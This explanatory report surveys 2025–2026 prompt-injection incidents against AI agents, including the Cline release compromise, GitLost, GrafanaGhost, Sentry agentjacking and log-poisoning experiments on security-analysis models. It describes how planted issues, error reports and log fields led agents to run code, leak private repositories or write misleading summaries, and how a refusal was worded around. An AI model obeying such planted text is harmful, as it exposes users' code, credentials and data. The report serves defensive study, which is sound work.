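At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, somebody used that credential to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program. According to Cline's advisory, reproduced in GitLab's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), the only change from the previous release was an added installation step that installed OpenClaw, a separate open-source agent. Cline published a clean version, 2.4.0, at 11:23 a.m., and seven minutes later marked 2.3.0 as a version not to use. The unauthorised version had been available for about eight hours. Cline's editor extensions, which have far more users, were unaffected.

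StepSecurity, which sells software-release monitoring, flagged the unauthorised version 14 minutes after it appeared. Likhith (2026) explains in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* that earlier releases came from Cline's build system and carried a cryptographic record of their origin. Someone had published this one by hand from a user account, without such a record.

OpenClaw is not malicious, but it can run commands and read files across the user's computer. Likhith argues that, once running, it could give an attacker a permanent foothold, because it can keep running in the background after the user removes Cline. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs, another security vendor, considered the overall impact low, because version 2.3.0 installed OpenClaw without setting up or starting that background service (The Hacker News, 2026). Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations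 that day. Cline found no evidence that anyone's data had been exposed, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*.

StepSecurity is also the source of the most quoted figure, about 4,000 downloads. The security blog grith.ai used the figure in a headline that LWN relayed, *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). The number of downloads can exceed the number of developer machines, because a developer may install a program more than once and automated build systems also download packages. Nobody has published a count of machines. The security company Socket put Cline's usual traffic at around 90,000 downloads a week, which is about 4,300 in eight hours. The 4,000 figure is therefore roughly normal for an eight-hour period and does not suggest that the attacker drew in extra victims.

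### What connects the bug report to the release

Nobody has shown publicly how the npm credential left Cline's systems (SafeDep, *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*). The circumstantial evidence is good, and most of it comes from records that Bargury (2026) recovered with an AI research tool for *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*.

On 28 January, twelve days before Khan published his findings, an account whose name imitated GitHub's automation opened an issue in Cline's real project. The title closely followed the wording of Khan's tests. The account closed the issue within minutes, then opened and closed several more over the next three days. Khan had left his test copy of the project public, and Bargury concludes that the attacker probably found it by watching Khan's activity on GitHub. Khan separately noticed odd failures in Cline's nightly release job between 31 January and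 3 February, which resembled the traces left by a cache-tampering tool he had published.

The link between these events and the release is an inference. The account no longer exists, nobody has identified its owner, and Bargury could not recover the attacker's deleted scripts. One person may have opened the issues, emailed Khan and published version 2.3.0, or three different people may have done so. The credential could also have leaked in some other way. Bargury is highly confident that the account's owner took the credentials and published the release. Because the added software was harmless, Bargury thinks that person was a bug hunter making a point.

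Other accounts differ in how certain they are that someone exploited the flaw. Khan qualified the claim with "presumably" in his original timeline. In a later update, quoted in Briefly's *AI coding assistant Cline compromised, installs OpenClaw*, he states that another person found his test and used it against Cline. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) also presents the exploitation as fact, and dates it to eight days after Khan's publication. Cline had removed the bot by then, so if the credential did leak through the bot, somebody must have taken it before 9 February. An unknown person probably used this flaw, but this is not established.

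The January activity is also relevant to whether Khan was right to publish. His article cannot have taught the attacker the method, although his public test copy may have. If Cline had acted on his report within three weeks, the bot would have been removed before the first planted issue arrived.

### Which steps needed the model

| Step in the suspected attack | Needed the model? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
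| A stranger's bug report runs code on the build machine | Yes | Do not let the agent run commands |
| Altered files pass from the bug-report job to the nightly release | No | Keep the shared cache out of release jobs |
| Credentials for the nightly version also work for full releases | No | Use separate packages and credentials |
| The exposed credential survives the clean-up | No | Use credentials that expire quickly |
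| Npm accepts a release made outside the build system | No | Switch off publishing with long-lived credentials |

Four of the five are familiar weaknesses in how projects build and publish software. The last is slightly puzzling because Cline announced after the incident that it was moving to short-lived credentials issued through its build system, but Likhith found that earlier releases had already used them. Endor Labs' *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* describes the long-lived credential as a way around that safer process, which suggests that Cline had adopted the new method without disabling the old one.

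Under the on/off test, the attack still counts against the model. If Cline had instead used a bot with fixed rules, which added a label when a title contained certain words and posted a standard reply, no title could have made it run a command that its programmers had not written. The shared cache and the powerful nightly credentials would still have existed, but an attacker could not have reached them through a bug report.

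Fixed rules are safe only if programmers write them carefully. A day before the first issue at Cline, the same account attacked a test project that the software company New Relic had set up for bug hunters. That attack involved no language model. Bargury found that an ordinary job in the project copied the name of a proposed code branch into a command, so the attacker put a command in the name. Snyk also describes the December 2024 attack on Ultralytics, in which outsiders used a badly configured GitHub Actions job to publish malicious packages.

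Programmers call this older flaw *script injection*. Its fix does not work for an agent, and neither does the fix for SQL injection. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two attacks by what the attacker must control. Script injection needs text that a command interpreter will accept as code, while an attack on an agent needs only text whose meaning influences what the agent does, which can be an ordinary sentence.

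### The same settings in other projects

Cline could have known about the danger, because the security company Aikido had described the same combination of settings early in December 2025, a few weeks before Cline added the bot. Daelman reports in *PromptPwnd* that at least five Fortune 500 companies had build jobs that gave an agent text from outsiders together with powerful tools and credentials.

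One of the affected projects was Google's Gemini CLI, a command-line assistant whose maintainers also used an agent to sort issues. Google had taken the standard precaution against script injection, but this did not stop the model from following instructions in an issue's text. The agent had far fewer tools than Cline's, mostly for reading, editing and commenting on issues. But the job also held secret keys, and an instruction in a bug report could make the agent write them into the public text of the issue. Aikido tested this on a private copy without real credentials, and Google fixed the flaw within four days of the report. Aikido calls the work the first confirmed real-world demonstration of its kind, although the theft was staged using real settings. The company sells a scanner that looks for the flaw, but it also released its detection rules for anyone to use.

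By default, Anthropic's and OpenAI's software for GitHub Actions do not run for people who cannot already change the code. Daelman calls the setting that removes this check in Anthropic's version "extremely dangerous". OpenAI's version needs a second unsafe setting before an attack can work. The cloud-security company Wiz found a weakness in the check when a project had loosened it to admit automated accounts. Wiz's *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions* traces the weakness to code that recognised such accounts only by name. OpenAI changed its software after the report, and Anthropic clarified its documentation. Wiz counted Anthropic's software in over 12,000 public *workflows*, the files that define a project's jobs.

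Wang and colleagues, who work at two universities and the AI security laboratory of the Chinese company 360, provide an estimate of how common the dangerous combination is. Their program traces text from outsiders through a workflow to an agent, and then to whatever the agent or a later script can do. Across 13,392 workflows in 10,792 projects, it flagged 519 possible flaws. The researchers judged 496 of them exploitable, about one for every 27 workflows, and 343 were previously unknown. When they wrote the paper, they had reported 187 of these. Most maintainers, like Cline, had not answered, but 26 had replied, and 24 cases had led to an acceptance or a fix.

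The consequences of the 496 flaws range from a wrong label to a stolen credential, because Wang and colleagues count any case in which an outsider can steer the agent or a later step. Their main example comes from OpenAI's Codex project, where an agent suggested labels for new issues and an ordinary script applied them. They also looked for access controls in 1,033 reusable components that GitHub's marketplace and search results presented as AI-assisted, and found them in 21. The situation is slightly better than that figure suggests, since 301 of the components used no language model, and popular ones such as Anthropic's do include a check.

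Whether a flaw of this kind leads to real damage also depends on the build system. *GitInject* (2026) points out that a simulated test can miss the network rules, machine isolation and exact permissions that decide the outcome. Cline's case supports this. Someone who checked only the agent's permissions would have concluded that it could do little harm, but the route to the release ran through a cache that the bug-report job did not need.

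### What the bot saved, and what a narrower one would do

Neither Khan nor Cline has published how much time the bot saved. Its purpose was reasonable, because popular open-source projects receive more reports than their maintainers can read, and many other projects use agents for the same work. But Cline's bot ran for only 50 days, and the company removed it within half an hour of the danger becoming public. For whatever reading time it saved, Cline risked letting a stranger push software to millions of developers, whose computers often hold credentials for other systems.

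Much of that risk was unnecessary, because sorting a bug report rarely requires running arbitrary commands on a build machine. Cline could have removed that ability, the bot's most dangerous, and kept most of the benefit. Khan recommends a bot that can read files and make only the GitHub requests that triage needs, but can't run other commands or write or edit files. He also advises Cline to keep the shared cache out of any job that holds publishing credentials, even if each build then takes a few minutes longer. Nightly versions should have their own package names and credentials, so that anyone who stole those credentials could publish only test versions.

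These measures do not depend on the model recognising an attack. Snyk, which has a partnership with Cline, recommends never pasting an outsider's text into the agent's instructions, and compares the practice with SQL injection. This helps less than it appears to, because the agent must still read the report to sort it. Daelman found that attacks on Anthropic's component nearly always worked for anyone who could trigger it, including when Claude fetched the text itself. Restricting the bot to trusted users is more effective, but then it cannot answer reports from strangers, which was its purpose.

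Google's case shows that a short list of tools is not enough if the bot can reach secrets, so Khan's narrower bot would also have to run without valuable credentials. Even then, an outsider could get it to apply a wrong label, give a misleading reply or, if it could close issues, close a genuine report of a security flaw. A maintainer can undo those mistakes if someone still checks what the bot has done. Cline told Khan that it was working on a safer design for any future bot, with stricter limits on its privileges and access to secrets.

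## Assistants that read outsiders' issues, logs and error reports: GitHub, Grafana and Sentry

Cline had built its bug-report bot from general-purpose parts. In 2026 GitHub launched a ready-made product for the same work, Agentic Workflows, designed on the assumption that outsiders would try to inject instructions. That July, a security company got one of these workflows to publish a file from a private project. Researchers had already reported similar faults in assistants connected to the monitoring tools Grafana, in April, and Sentry, in June. GitHub, Grafana and Sentry all store text that outsiders can write, and an assistant later reads it with access that those outsiders lack.

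### GitLost and GitHub's Agentic Workflows

A team using Agentic Workflows describes a task in plain English, such as sorting new issues, writing tests or updating documentation. GitHub's software converts the description into a GitHub Actions job that runs a coding agent, such as Claude or GitHub's own Copilot (a different product from the office assistant).

GitHub's *Under the hood* (March 2026) explains the defences. The engineers assumed that "an agent will try to read and write state that it shouldn't", and they listed issues among the ways an attacker could trick it. They therefore run the agent in an isolated container behind a firewall and keep access keys out of the container. The agent can read from GitHub but can only propose changes. After it finishes, ordinary code rejects kinds of change that the team did not allow, limits the number of changes, and removes secrets and web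 addresses. An attacker who took over an agent like this would have found it much harder to reach release credentials than at Cline.

Sasi Levi of Noma Security, who also found the ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce's assistant, tested for gaps in these defences. *GitLost* describes a workflow that started when somebody assigned an issue to a team member. The agent read the issue's title and text and replied in a public comment. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, where GitHub stores each project's code, including private ones.

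Noma's researchers opened an issue in a public repository, disguised as a sales executive's follow-up to a customer meeting. Its requests included one for the contents of files in other repositories. After GitHub's automation assigned the issue, the agent fetched the README (the file that introduces a project) from one public and one private repository and posted both in a public comment.

According to Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026), Copilot refused the planted request when it stood alone. The researchers tried variations until a small change of wording made the request look like part of the task already under way, and Copilot complied. Khan's work on Cline's bot had also shown that an average refusal rate gives little protection when an attacker can practice beforehand.

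GitHub's fixed checks on the agent's output did not stop the leak either, probably because the comment contained nothing they looked for. The team had allowed the agent to post comments, and an ordinary README need not contain any keys or links. None of the checks described in GitHub's March article compared who could read the file with who could read the comment. GitHub had identified this gap, and the same article promised controls "in the coming months" that would consider whether a repository was public or private and who had written the text.

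### What organisation-wide read access changed

According to GitHub's documentation, the GitHub tools available to an agent in Agentic Workflows can by default read only the current repository and public ones. An organisation has to set up additional authentication to let the agent read other private repositories. Levi's claim that an attacker only had to open an issue in a public repository of an organisation that used Agentic Workflows is therefore too broad. With the default settings, such an issue could have made the agent post only text that was already public.

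The extra access therefore turned a misbehaving comment bot into a way to read private code, and the amount of code at risk depended on how many repositories the organisation had opened to the agent. Vijendra Malhotra, a technology executive quoted in InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), advised companies to treat everything in those repositories as "one well-crafted issue away from public".

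GitHub also offers a lockdown mode, in which an agent working in a public repository sees only issues, proposed changes and comments from people who can already change the code. According to GitHub's documentation, the mode turns on automatically for public repositories when a team supplies its own access token, which a workflow would need to access other private repositories. With lockdown mode on, a stranger's issue should not reach the agent through GitHub's tools.

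The text may have got through in Noma's test because GitHub introduced the automatic setting after the test, or because the workflow had lockdown switched off, which GitHub allows for workflows that must process everybody's text. The issue may also have come from an account that GitHub trusted, since Noma owned all the repositories involved. In that case, the test would show that the agent obeys text in an issue, but would be weaker evidence that a stranger could have supplied the text.

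### GitHub's response to GitLost

Noma told GitHub about the flaw before publishing. The Next Web's *GitLost* reports that the researchers thought no code change could fix it, and proposed a warning in the documentation about sharing keys between repositories. GitHub had not added the warning when the article appeared, and did not answer questions from the news site The Register.

Noma is right that a code change cannot make the model reliably ignore planted instructions, but ordinary code can block the agent from posting a private repository's text in public, or keep strangers' text away from an agent that can read private code. GitHub has built controls that do the latter. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes one setting that limits which repositories the agent can read and another that sets a minimum level of trust for the text it sees.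 These filters can only narrow the agent's access, so a mistake in them cannot give it more than its credentials already allowed.

GitLost can be seen as a flaw in GitHub's product or in one customer's settings, depending partly on emphasis. Noma, which sells protection for AI agents, called it a critical vulnerability. Expert Insights used the word "misconfigured" in its headline and described an over-permissioned workflow with a guardrail that the researchers could get around with prompting. Both descriptions fit the facts. The workflow had more access than it needed, but teams usually give an agent access to several repositories to get better answers, and nothing in its ordinary behaviour would warn them of the risk.

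Cross (2026), in *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues*, knew of no confirmed real attack as of September. On 28 October GitHub made Agentic Workflows generally available on its Free, Team and Enterprise plans (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*). The released version gives agents read-only access by default and uses separate jobs to make changes. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that these protections do not cover custom jobs or workflows that give the agent direct write access, so the product's safety still depends on the customer's settings.

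GitHub had reason to expect an attack like this. In May 2025, Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* described how Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner had planted an issue in a public repository and got an assistant to reveal private information about the developer using it. The assistant reached GitHub through the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to other software. A program that offers its data or functions this way is called an MCP server. Unlike the GitLost workflow, which ran by itself, the 2025 attack required a developer to be working with the assistant.

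Under the on/off test, GitLost is attributable to the model for the same reason as the Cline attack, because no issue could send a fixed-rule bot to another repository. Noma's most useful recommendations are to limit the agent's permissions and what it can post publicly.

### GrafanaGhost

Engineers use Grafana to monitor computer systems. It collects measurements and logs from many sources and displays them as charts. SecurityWeek's *GrafanaGhost* notes that it often has access to a company's financial figures, customer information and infrastructure details. Grafana Labs, which makes Grafana, has added an AI assistant that can answer questions about this data.

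Noma published GrafanaGhost on 7 April 2026, three months before GitLost. Instructions planted by an outsider could make Grafana's assistant send company data to a server the outsider controlled. As in EchoLeak, the data left in a request for an image. The researchers got past Grafana's content security policy, its check on where images came from, and the model's own refusals. According to SiliconANGLE's *‘GrafanaGhost’ vulnerability allowed for silent data exfiltration through AI workflows* (2026), the theft required no phishing or user approval and left no visible sign.

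Grafana Labs accepted that its image-handling code had a flaw and fixed it promptly after Noma's report, but rejected the rest of Noma's description. Hackread's *GrafanaGhost Vulnerability Allows Silent Data Theft via AI Injection* reports that Grafana's security chief, Joe McManus, denied that the attack was zero-click or could run by itself. He said a user would have had to tell the assistant repeatedly to act on malicious instructions in the logs, even after the assistant had warned about them. The company had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

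Noma stood by its account. According to a summary on daily.dev, it replied that the attack took fewer than two steps and ran silently, with no warning visible to the user.

Noma and Grafana Labs agree that planted text could influence the assistant and that the image code let data out, but they disagree about what the user had to do. The attack was zero-click in the usual sense if an engineer only had to ask about some logs, because that is what the assistant is for, but not if the engineer had to insist after a warning. The dispute about severity depends on whether the warning appeared, which an independent researcher could check by repeating the attack on the old version. Each company has an interest in its own answer, since Noma sells AI security and Grafana Labs wants customers to keep using the assistant.

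It is also unclear where the attacker would have put the text. Grafana mentioned instructions in logs in its reply, but according to the daily.dev summary they would have been on web pages the attacker controlled. The location affects how many people could have tried the attack. Logs often record what visitors send to a system, so almost anyone on the internet may be able to add a line to them, whereas a web page has no effect until the assistant has a reason to load it.

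Grafana's fix, like most of Microsoft's fixes for Copilot, blocked only the route for sending data out, so planted text could still influence what the assistant tells an engineer about a failing system.

### Sentry and the "agentjacking" attack

Sentry collects error reports. When an app crashes on somebody's phone or in their browser, it sends Sentry a description of what went wrong for the app's developers to read. Developers now also connect Sentry to coding agents through an MCP server, so they can ask an agent to look up and fix an error.

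Tenet Security, which found the flaw, named the attack agentjacking. Sentry has to accept reports from every copy of an app, so the key that lets an app send them is not secret. An outsider can use the key to file a false error report containing instructions. According to a news article titled *Agentjacking*, the attack begins when a developer asks an AI agent to fix the error. The agent then runs the outsider's code on the developer's machine with the developer's permissions. The outsider does not need to steal a password or break into any system first.

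Vaughan (2026) reports in *Agentjacking* that Tenet's attack succeeded 85% of the time across Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex CLI, three widely used coding agents. In what Tenet called controlled testing, the attack exposed credentials at more than 100 organisations. If so, Tenet's evidence extends well beyond its own systems, unlike Noma's evidence for GitLost.

Attacks in the Gray Swan competition succeeded far less often, probably because competitors usually had to get a model to do something unrelated to its task. A developer who asks an agent to fix an error wants it to act on the error report, and a false report can present a harmful step as the fix without having to change the agent's goal.

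Success rates also depend on versions and settings. Every attempt against Claude Code failed in the Trajectory Labs evaluation, but that evaluation used auto mode and different attacks, so it does not contradict Tenet's result. Neither result reliably predicts how often attacks would succeed against a developer's own setup.

Tenet told Sentry about the problem on 3 June 2026 and, according to Vaughan, published its findings on 9 June. VPNCentral's *Agentjacking Attack Can Trick AI Coding Agents Into Running Hacker-Controlled Code* repeats Tenet's statement that Sentry acknowledged the report and added a filter across its whole service for one specific string of text. Such a filter stops copies of the published attack, but anyone can still send a report that an agent reads as help with a task. Some coverage adds that Sentry declined to go further because it did not think it could defend against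 the attack from its own side.

Sentry has a reasonable case, because it stores text and returns it on request, and it cannot verify that an error happened on a stranger's phone. Before coding agents existed, a false report could do little more than waste a developer's time. Sentry could mark the text as untrusted before an agent receives it, but a model may overlook such marks, as the research on role confusion found. The agent's makers and users have more control, because they decide whether it can run commands without asking.

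VPNCentral advises developers to assume that logs and error reports may contain hostile instructions, and not to let agents run terminal commands automatically. Requiring approval before each command protects developers if they read and understand the command. But a harmful step can look like routine preparation, as it did in Khan's test of Cline's bot, and people who approve dozens of commands a day may stop reading them closely.

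Microsoft's MCP server for Azure DevOps, a service in which teams store code and review changes to it, had a similar weakness. Researchers at Manifold Security reported in July 2026 that somebody could hide instructions in the description of a *pull request*, which is a proposed change to the code. If a developer asked an agent to review the change, the agent could carry out those instructions with the developer's permissions. According to eSecurity Planet's *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, Microsoft had built a protection against prompt injection into the server but applied it inconsistently, and pull request descriptions did not have it. The protection might not have stopped a determined attacker, but leaving it off one field is an ordinary programming mistake that Microsoft can correct everywhere at once.

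### Log text in Google's Gemini Cloud Assist

In 2025 Tenable, which sells software for finding vulnerabilities, reported an attack through logs on Gemini Cloud Assist. This assistant helps Google's cloud customers run their systems and can explain log entries. According to SecurityWeek, an outsider could send a specially written request to a company's system, which would record part of it in the logs. If an employee then asked Cloud Assist to explain that entry, the assistant would process the outsider's text as well.

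The outsider did not need an account with the company or with Google. Computers have recorded strangers' requests in this way for decades, and security staff rely on those records to investigate attacks. The text was harmless to earlier log software that only stored and displayed it.

Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* rates the flaw as medium. The attacker could potentially misuse the Google services connected to the assistant, or get it to show the employee a convincing phishing link. The employee would still have had to click the link, but it would have appeared inside Google's own product, in an answer the employee had asked for, which makes it more believable than the same link in an email.

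Tenable's *The Trifecta* confirms that Google fixed this flaw and two others reported with it. Particle's *Google Patches 'Gemini Trifecta' Flaws Enabling Indirect Prompt Injection* reports that Google stopped showing clickable links in its log summaries and made further changes to help the assistant resist planted instructions. Removing clickable links works whatever the attacker writes, and users lose little because a log summary rarely needs them. It does not stop log text from changing the assistant's verdict on an event, which other researchers have tested.

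### CodeRabbit, where the model was not the way in

CodeRabbit sells an AI reviewer that comments on proposed changes to source code. In January 2025 Kudelski Security, a security services company, told CodeRabbit about a much more serious breach than any of those above. *How We Exploited CodeRabbit* (Amiet, 2025) describes how a pull request let the researchers run their own code on CodeRabbit's production servers. They obtained its secret keys, could have reached its database, and gained read and write access to a million repositories, including private ones.

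BeyondMachines' *CodeRabbit patches remote code execution flaw exposing repositories* traces the breach to Rubocop, a Ruby code checker, rather than to the language model. Rubocop was one of the conventional checking programs that CodeRabbit also ran on each change. It takes its settings from a file in the project it is checking, so whoever proposed a change could also supply settings that made Rubocop run code. During the attack, the AI reviewer read the same pull request and posted a comment warning of a critical security risk.

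Under the on/off test, the model did not cause this breach, because the attack would have worked with the model switched off. Running Rubocop in an isolated environment, without access to the company's keys, would have prevented most of the damage. Using the product still exposed customers to the attack. They had given an outside company permission to change their code so that its reviewer could work, and a flaw in any part of the service could let an attacker use that permission.

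CodeRabbit thanked the researchers and wrote that their report had let it fix the flaw before anyone could exploit it maliciously. BeyondMachines notes that the vulnerability never received a CVE number, so customers searching the public CVE catalogue for the product would not have found the flaw.

Kudelski's researchers then broke into a second AI code reviewer, Qodo. *How We Exploited Qodo* (Amiet, 2026) describes how they obtained a key with full administrator rights over Qodo's cloud account, and how they could run code on the server behind its GitHub app. An attacker could have used that server to change customers' code. Qodo's *Our response to a recent vulnerability disclosure* says the company has fixed the flaw and found no sign that anyone had exploited it or accessed customer data.

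### Who can write, what the assistant can reach, and who must act first

| Finding | Who can write the text | What the assistant can reach | What a person must do first | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLost (Noma, July 2026) | Anyone who can open a public issue, unless filters hide it | Other repositories the organisation has opened to the agent | Nothing, if automation assigns the issue | No specific fix reported; customers can set filters |
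| GrafanaGhost (Noma, April 2026) | An outsider, through logs or a web page | Data in the company's Grafana | Disputed: ordinary use, or repeated requests despite warnings | Image code fixed |
| Agentjacking (Tenet, June 2026) | Anyone with the app's non-secret key | Everything the developer can do on their machine | Ask the agent to fix the error | Filter for one string; design unchanged |
| Azure DevOps (Manifold, July 2026) | Anyone who can propose a change | Whatever the developer's permissions allow | Ask the agent to review the change | Existing protection missed one field |
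| Gemini Cloud Assist (Tenable, 2025) | Anyone whose request the system logs | Connected Google services, and the employee's trust | Ask for an explanation, and click in the phishing case | Links removed from summaries, model hardened |

Companies have little control over who writes the text these assistants read. Public bug trackers, web server logs and error collectors all exist to record what strangers send. Azure DevOps is a partial exception, because many company projects accept changes only from staff and contractors. GitHub's filters can hide strangers' text from an agent. GitHub Next gives the example of a workflow that sorts only issues from trusted contributors, but much of a popular project's workload comes from other people.

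What the assistant can access is easier to change, though how much usefulness or convenience is lost depends on the job. An agent that sorts public bug reports rarely needs access to private repositories, so an organisation can remove it and lose almost nothing. An agent that fixes errors has to edit and run code. A developer could run it on a separate machine that holds no valuable credentials, but this is less convenient than using a laptop that is already signed in to everything. Agents that borrow a person's permissions, as in the Sentry and Azure DevOps cases, are the hardest to limit, because nobody chose those permissions with an agent in mind.

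Severity scores depend heavily on whether a person must act first, and Grafana Labs relied on the same point in its defence. That factor should count for less here, because the attacker's error report helps prompt developers to ask the agent about the error, which is the action the attack needs. Asking an assistant to explain a log entry also gives the employee no chance to notice anything wrong. A human step protects the organisation when it comes after the model has read the text but before anything happens, such as when a developer reads a proposed command and can refuse it.

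## Experiments with attacker-written logs

The flaw in Gemini Cloud Assist showed that an outsider can get text into a company's logs just by sending a request. During an attempted break-in, the logs record the web addresses the attacker requested, the browser name their software gave and the usernames they tried. The attacker can put instructions in this text, so they don't have to send a separate email or bug report and hope an assistant reads it. A security tool reads the instructions when it checks the logs for break-in attempts. Failed attempts deliver the instructions just as well as successful ones, since servers usually record both.

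The defender can't solve this by ignoring strangers' text, because in a log that text is the evidence the model has to judge. GitHub, by contrast, can hide strangers' issues from an agent, though doing so has drawbacks.

LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs* describes a small 2025 demonstration by SpiderLabs, the security company's research team. The team planted text in the browser name of a web request and in the username of a failed login, then asked two models to summarise the logs. Both summaries gave a false network address for the attacker's computer, and neither mentioned the change. An analyst who relied on them would have investigated or blocked the wrong machine. The original log entries were unchanged, so anyone who opened them would have seen the true address and the planted text. SpiderLabs did not name the models and published only single examples, so the demonstration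 shows that the attack can work but not how often it does.

### Which planted text worked, and on which tasks

*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) measured how often attacks that plant text in logs succeed. The researchers tested 48 combinations of four attack types, four defences and three tasks, each on 200 artificial log entries modelled on two public research datasets. Of these entries, 120 represented malicious activity, such as attempts to break into a database or guess passwords. The researchers planted text in one field of each malicious entry and left the 80 harmless entries unchanged.

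The model was gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. It had to label each entry, summarise it or recommend a response, and it had no tools. The imagined attacker had no access to the company's network and knew that some model would read the logs, but did not know its instructions.

The experiments used four types of planted text. The first was a direct order to disregard earlier instructions. The second was a false claim that someone with authority had already cleared the event. The third imitated the formatting that marks the end of a log entry or records a verdict. The fourth was an instruction presented as encoded data.

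Pandey and Bhujang tested these attacks with no defence, and then with labels around each field and a warning that the contents were data. They also tested the labels combined with either a filter that removed suspicious words or a rule that limited the model's answers to a few fixed forms.

Direct orders and fake encoding never got a malicious entry labelled benign, even with no defence. False claims of authority got 82 of 120 malicious entries (68%) labelled benign with no defence, 15% with labels, 22% with the filter and 33% with fixed answers. The model recognised the malicious entries despite the direct orders and fake encoding, so the false claims caused the errors.

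Fixed answers did worse here than labels alone, by more than the margin of error, which was seven to nine percentage points. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that the claim has already influenced the model before the rule restricts its answer, and that having few answers to choose from then leads to more benign verdicts. They did not test this explanation separately.

Average success across all attacks and tasks fell from 26.6% with no defence to 17.3% with labels, 13.2% with the filter and 11.8% with fixed answers. These averages include two attack types that almost never worked, which a competent attacker would not use. Without them, the average fell from about 50% to about 24%. The table gives the success rate of the most effective attack type in each case, which is closer to what a defender should plan for.

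| Defence | Labelling entries | Summarising | Recommending a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% | 39% |
| Labels and a warning | 17% | 75% | 37% |
| Labels and a word filter | 22% | 35% | 21% |
| Labels and fixed answers | 33% | 38% | 20% |

No defence was best for every task, and the researchers did not test the filter and the fixed answers together. Their results also cover only malicious entries, so they do not show whether a defence made the model raise more false positives.

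### Why summaries fared worst

Forged structure corrupted 96% of summaries with no defence and 38% with fixed answers. A label is a single judgement, but a summary also requires the model to choose which facts matter, what to leave out and how to express doubt, and planted text can distort any of those choices. In the undefended test, Pandey and Bhujang found no summaries that explicitly called the attack benign. The corrupted summaries left the attack out, played it down or stated that nobody needed to act. A company that checked its tool by searching for attacks wrongly marked benign would therefore have missed nearly all of the corrupted summaries.

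The 96% figure is probably less exact than the labelling figures, because someone has to define what counts as playing down an attack in a summary. The one corrupted summary the researchers print describes an obvious database attack as routine traffic and calls it benign, which is hard to reconcile with their count of zero. But the difference between tasks is large enough that it would remain even if the scoring were somewhat rough.

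The model made bad recommendations less often than it wrote bad summaries, but each bad recommendation was to do nothing about a real attack. Pandey and Bhujang propose requiring the model to cite the fields that support a benign verdict. Ordinary software could then check whether an outsider wrote those fields. An outsider writes nearly all the fields in a web request, so many benign verdicts would still need other evidence, such as the server's response.

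The researchers also built a simulated analyst, a program without a language model, and based its behaviour on earlier studies of prompt injection. It predicted that direct orders would hide 92% of malicious entries, but they actually hid none. Model developers have trained against that wording, so a company that tests only direct orders will get reassuring results that are little evidence of safety. The mismatch is also a reason to be cautious about applying results for gpt-4o-mini to newer models.

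### What retrieval contributes

Pandey and Bhujang gave the model every log entry. A SOC may collect far more logs than a model can read, so many tools first search for the relevant ones, as Copilot does with an employee's mail and files. In this design, called *retrieval-augmented generation*, the software cuts the logs into pieces and gives the model only those that best match the analyst's question.

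Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* tested a system of this kind in 2026 with five small open models running on local machines. The simulated analyst asked for a summary of login anomalies and attempts to reach files outside a website's public folders. An attacker had planted text in the browser name of a logged request. The attack succeeded in 362 of 2,250 runs (16.1%).

An attack counted as successful if the summary included the attacker's email address, for example as the contact for reporting the incident. It did not have to hide the suspicious activity, which the summaries in the project's examples still mentioned. An analyst reading them would have known that something was wrong, but might have sent the details to the intruder.

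The overall rate combines nine very different conditions. The project varied the number of logs and planted either one entry, several copies of it, or one entry disguised as the kind of security event the analyst had asked about.

| What the attacker planted | 10 logs | 50 logs | 100 logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One entry | 60.4% | 0% | 0% (never retrieved) |
| Several copies | 13.6% | 14.0% | 1.2% |
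| One disguised entry | 55.6% | 0% (never retrieved) | 0% |

Two conditions, both with only ten logs, produced 290 of the 362 successes. In the two cells marked "never retrieved", the search step did not pass the planted entry to the model, so those zeros don't measure the model's resistance. In the other two cells with a zero, the model always received the planted entry but never followed it.

Retrieval can therefore protect a model by accident, but an attacker can also influence which entries are retrieved. An analyst who asks about attacks gets the entries that look most like attacks, and attackers write those entries. In the project's words, "relevance is also what an attacker can imitate".

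A large number of logs is not a dependable defence either. The disguised entry never reached the model among 50 logs but always did among 100, which dilution alone cannot explain. The result may depend on details such as how the software split the logs. Small batches are also common in real work. The project's examples are quiet periods, small organisations, the time just after a new log file starts, and investigations that an analyst has narrowed to a few suspicious events. Small teams may be the most exposed, since they have fewer logs and fewer people to check a summary.

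Planting one copy among ten logs worked much better than planting several copies. The project suggests that the models may have treated repeated text as noise, but it did not test this explanation.

Attack success also varied by model, averaging about 26% over the nine conditions for Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, 13.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, 11.8% for Gemma 2 9B and 2.4% for Phi-3 Mini. Phi-3 Mini may have failed to follow the planted instructions because it is bad at following instructions in general. If so, it would also write poorer summaries, so its low rate doesn't necessarily make it the best choice.

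### How much better newer models do

The models in these two experiments are all small and date from 2023 or 2024. SOCs may still have reason to use such models, because reading logs in bulk is expensive and some organisations want to keep security data on their own machines. But leading models now resist prompt injection much better, and their developers publish figures on this. VentureBeat reported the figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported those for Opus 5, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported those for three versions of GPT-5.6.

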